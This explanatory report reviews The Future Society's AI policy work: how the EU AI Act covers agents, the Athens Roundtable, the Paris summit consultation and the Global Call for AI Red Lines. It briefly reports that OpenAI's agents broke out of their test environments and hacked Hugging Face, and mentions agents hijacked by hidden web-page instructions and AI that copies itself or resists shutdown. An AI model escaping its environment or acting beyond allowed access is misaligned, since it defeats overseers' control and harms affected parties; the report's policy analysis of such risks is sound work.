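In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the draft, Staes-Polet (2025) explained that an agent is a general-purpose model with extra software, called scaffolding, that lets it do things like use outside tools. The rules for models therefore apply to its maker. If the agent also counts as a high-risk system, the company that builds it and the organisation that uses it have a second set of duties.

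TFS then divided the work. To identify risks, for example, the model's maker would map the broad ways an agent could cause harm, the company building the agent would work out specific scenarios, and the user would do little more than fill in a form. TFS put particular responsibility on model makers because they have the most money and expertise.

The paper by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, which first appeared in March 2026, is more pessimistic. It accepts that the Act covers agents but finds that many of its requirements fit them badly. Gardhouse and Oueslati summarised the problems in a May 2026 article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*:

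- **Performance.** High-risk systems must be accurate, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct answer to compare its decisions with.
- **Misuse.** Only model makers must deal with the risk that criminals will use agents for attacks. Companies that build agents have general cybersecurity duties, and the attacks the Act lists don't include hidden instructions on a web page that hijack an agent.
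- **Privacy.** The Act's data rules assume a fixed set of data that a company can check before release, while an agent keeps collecting information as it works.
- **Equity.** Agents may mostly benefit people who can afford them, and they can repeat biased decisions over long tasks. The Act's main check, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, leaves out many private uses, including hiring.
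- **Oversight.** The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system. Stopping an agent doesn't undo a payment it has already made.

The Future Society wants the AI Office to tell model makers how to limit loss of control and how to address harm that arises only when several AI agents interact. It also wants the standards committees to address agents explicitly.

The European Commission takes a calmer view. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which isn't a reply to TFS, says the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents" and that a model's autonomy or use of tools can help decide whether it poses systemic risk. But the Commission calls its thinking preliminary and has sought bids for work on testing agents' safety.

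These positions are compatible, since a law can apply to agents and still suit them poorly. The Commission has also dealt with part of the problem in draft guidelines from May 2026, under which a company can't keep an all-purpose agent out of the high-risk category just by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service.

Other EU laws can fill gaps in the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists laws that companies offering agents must also follow, including the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the Cyber Resilience Act. These may cover some of the privacy and security problems, but they help less when an agent makes an irreversible mistake.

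### The law in December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, as scheduled. A month earlier, 44 chief executives of European companies had asked for a two-year delay, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. Models that were already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has also drafted procedures for evaluating models and bringing cases. Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute commented on the draft in April in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

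In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) noted that the Act's risk-based structure remains intact.

In its work on agents, TFS had raised the problem that companies building on another firm's AI often know too little about it. One amendment addresses this problem. If a company turns another firm's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now share technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses.

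TFS doesn't seem to have campaigned much on the Omnibus. As of May 2026, its press page listed nothing about it. The page listed Gardhouse and Oueslati's article, in which they asked for standards that cover agents, ideally before the high-risk duties begin. The postponement of those duties gives the standards committees until at least December 2027. Model makers' duties already apply, so the guidance Gardhouse and Oueslati wanted from the AI Office is more urgent.

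## International campaigns, from the Athens Roundtable to the call for red lines

While lobbying in Brussels on a single law, TFS has also tried to get governments to agree on international AI rules. It has done this through a yearly conference, a consultation for the February 2025 Paris AI summit and, since September 2025, a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous kinds of AI.

### The Athens Roundtable

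The first Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law took place in Greece in September 2019. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019), its 80-odd participants focused fairly narrowly on whether AI tools for legal work do what they should and whether the people running them are competent.

By 2022 the event had become a general conference on AI policy. TFS and ELONtech, a European observatory on law and new technologies, organised the fourth edition, which opened at the European Parliament in Brussels. The Future Society's *Fourth Edition of The Athens Roundtable Program* (2022) lists the Parliament, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the IEEE, the law firm Cravath and Amazon Web Services as co-hosts. Amazon was co-hosting with a parliament that was then working on the AI Act, though there is no evidence that the company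 shaped the programme. The fifth edition moved to George Washington University in Washington, where several members of Congress took part, according to the Elliott School's *IISTP Co-Hosts the Fifth Edition of the Athens Roundtable* (2023).

The December 2024 edition drew 135 people in person and 830 online, from 108 countries. A year later, 140 people met at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. The UN's technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, Juha Heikkilä of the AI Office, and Liam Booth-Smith, who works on policy at the AI company Anthropic, were among the speakers. So was Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which was one of TFS's five major donors in 2023.

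In its preview of the London event, *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), TFS described its purpose as bringing together people "who don't always have the opportunity to speak with each other". The morning panels were for a public audience, while the two afternoon sessions, on unacceptable risks and serious incidents, were closed.

The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) lists three ways the participants thought countries could cooperate: agreeing on red lines, setting up common systems for reporting AI incidents, and connecting the two, since an incident can show that AI is getting close to a red line or that governments need a new one. The summary also favours strengthening existing international forums over relying mainly on new institutions.

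These recommendations are not binding. They are very close to TFS's own positions, as one would expect when TFS sets the agenda and writes the summary. The roundtable is better evidence of whom TFS can convene than of what those people would have concluded without it. It is unclear whether TFS has planned an eighth edition.

### The Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit on February 10 and 11, 2025. Beforehand, TFS worked with the online consultation platform Make.org, the French Digital Council and two academic institutes to ask the public and experts what the summit should do.

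Make.org ran the public part from September 16 to November 4, 2024. Anyone could propose ideas online and vote on others' ideas. According to *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 participants submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes. The analysts looked for consensus among proposals with more than 60% of votes in favour, and for controversy among those with less support and more than 15% against. Participants agreed on keeping AI under human control, labelling AI-generated content and limiting AI's environmental impact. They disagreed about whether to use AI in schools, let it handle government paperwork, or stop using it altogether.

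TFS led the expert part, which reached more than 200 people from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations. (It has also described them as 200 expert organisations.) The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* combines the results into five priorities:

- global governance that gives civil society and poorer countries a real say
- safety standards, with clear thresholds and a public report card on companies' commitments
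- AI education
- environmental sustainability, including a "GreenAI Leaderboard"
- AI projects in the public interest, for example in health care

The exercise drew more than 11,000 participants, but they chose to take part, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people. TFS called the exercise worldwide, but the public report compares the participants' age and gender with data from France's national statistics office, which suggests that many of them were French.

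The summit mostly addressed the less contentious priorities. It launched Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, along with observatories on AI and work and a leaderboard for AI's energy use, much like the one in the consultation. The final statement also covered access to AI, ethics and sustainability, but the US and the UK didn't sign it, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*. Safety received little attention. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised", with presentations on security threats held in hotels around the city. The French government wanted to promote investment and had its own reasons to choose these topics, so the overlap doesn't show that the consultation influenced its choices.

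TFS and the French think tank Renaissance Numérique then surveyed civil society groups. At an event on the summit's second day, 61 participants suggested ways to fill gaps in AI governance. The organisers condensed the suggestions to ten options, and 44 groups ranked them between February 15 and 25. An option got ten points for each first place, nine for each second place and so on. Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025), in *10 AI Governance Priorities*, reported these averages:

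| Option | Average score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding red lines | 7.25 |
| Independent audits and checks on safety commitments, with penalties | 6.52 |
| Plans for managing AI crises | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular scientific reports on AI risks | 4.21 |
| "AI for Good" projects | 3.77 |
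| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular AI summits | 3.16 |

Jeanmaire and colleagues overstate the result when they see "overwhelming consensus" on legally binding measures, because an option that every group ranked third or fourth would also score between 7 and 8. The organisers sent the survey through civil society networks and the answers were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 44 groups were already campaigning for red lines. The wording probably also raised support for the first option, which was about systems "incompatible with human rights obligations" that few such groups would want to defend. Jeanmaire and colleagues themselves describe the sample as modest and the ranking as a starting point.

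### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Seven months later, on September 22, 2025, TFS launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for the option at the top of that list, with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. The call urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

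More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By July 2026 the total on the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, had risen to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Some signatories work for leading AI companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, but their signatures don't commit their employers. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

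Niki Iliadis of TFS and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA are the lead organisers. Miailhe signed as TFS's "Founder and Non-Executive Chairman", so he apparently still chaired the board in September 2025 or later.

The website gives ten examples of possible red lines. Six are about how people use AI:

- handing over decisions to launch nuclear weapons
- killing people without meaningful human control
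- mass surveillance and social scoring
- deceiving users into thinking they are talking to a human
- producing child sexual abuse material or manipulating children
- manipulating large populations with superhuman powers of persuasion

The other four are about what AI systems can do. They would rule out the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can copy or improve themselves without permission, and systems that nobody can shut down immediately after losing control of them.

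The campaign doesn't endorse any of these lines and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That surely made it easier to collect signatures, because someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons and someone who mainly worries about AI escaping human control could both sign. The long list of signatories therefore shows support for having limits, but reveals little about which limits they would accept.

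The organisers respond that agreement is emerging. They held six workshops in five countries in the first six months, and report that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. It is doubtful that these surfaced independently, since people at a red lines workshop have probably seen the campaign's examples. One of the six events was the London roundtable. TFS's summary of the red lines discussion there mentions neither loss of control nor children's safety, although its list may be incomplete.

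*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website that promotes the campaign, cites the Paris consultation and a civil society poll as signs of growing international consensus. The citizens consulted favored restricting AI in some fields, but none of their 15 most popular ideas was an international ban on dangerous systems, so the consultation is weak support for the campaign's demand.

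### Defining and enforcing a red line

The OECD article sets out how a red line could work in practice. Policymakers would first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use specific cases to shrink the grey area. Whether an AI system has copied itself without permission is a fairly concrete question, but "power-seeking" is much harder to define, because a system may have good reasons to get more computing power for a task. The article suggests a definition based on actions that leave the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", though an agent that installs useful software might already meet it.

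Once a red line is clearly defined, developers would have to show before release that their system won't cross it, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Testing a sample of ordinary requests wouldn't be enough, because people search for prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

The article says developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove this, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough, and a better understanding might well show that the models would cross the line. It concludes that developers should in that case build different systems, and that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, whether or not companies can currently meet it. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said at the launch that companies could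 comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", as The Verge Today reported.

This is consistent, but it makes the proposal far more radical than the phrase "red lines" suggests. If governments demanded this kind of proof for behaviours such as helping with biological weapons, they could ban most of the leading models already in use. A government that would readily condemn AI-made bioweapons may not accept such a ban. A weaker standard, such as passing tests run by outside experts, would be easier to agree on but would give less assurance.

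The campaign proposes enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that checks compliance. Iliadis told reporters at the launch that companies' voluntary policies "fall short for real enforcement" and that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth".

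The comparison with nuclear inspections is limited, because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, while a company or an army can copy an AI model in secret. Bans on uses may be the hardest to check, since a state would have to let outsiders into its security services to prove that it doesn't use AI for mass surveillance. Red lines on how the most powerful models behave look more practical, because relatively few companies can build such models and inspectors could test them directly.

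### What governments have done

The campaign's roadmap was more modest than its main demand. The campaign hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026 and that the UN would hold a global consultation on them by July. By the end of the year, either a UN resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would launch them. Even if everything had gone to plan, governments would probably only have decided to start negotiating by the deadline.

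The New Delhi summit doesn't seem to have produced the endorsement. The campaign's account of its progress mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but no agreement between states on red lines. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society still had limited influence at these meetings, including New Delhi.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), a new scientific panel presented a preliminary report that stressed the need for guardrails, and Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a global AI fund, a network for building countries' AI skills and an initiative on environmental transparency. The child safety pledge overlaps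 with one of the campaign's examples, but none of this amounts to an agreement on red lines. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House had predicted that the new UN mechanisms would be "mostly powerless", according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*.

The idea gained an important supporter in September, when the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But Türk can't commit any government to them. On September 22, exactly a year after the campaign's launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the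 campaign's claim that Vice President Vance supports binding international guardrails.

The campaign argues that treaties can start without reluctant powers, as the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons did. But the countries with nuclear weapons never joined the treaty banning them and have kept their weapons. An AI treaty without the US would leave out the country where several leading developers are based, though its members could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets.

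Governments have shown signs of narrower cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a limited US–China deal on AI incidents. On September 23, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, two months after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. TFS's other international priority, sharing information about incidents, may therefore be easier to achieve than red lines.

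On November 23, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The initiative is probably the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, on which TFS has advised governments. The countries behind it are the closest thing so far to the coalition that the campaign wanted, but endorsing a call commits them to much less than accepting enforceable bans would.

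With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline for an enforceable agreement. A resolution or joint statement that opens negotiations is still possible, but there is no sign of one. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres's timetable runs to November 2027 and he leaves office at the end of December. His successor will therefore have to persuade countries to keep to the timetable.
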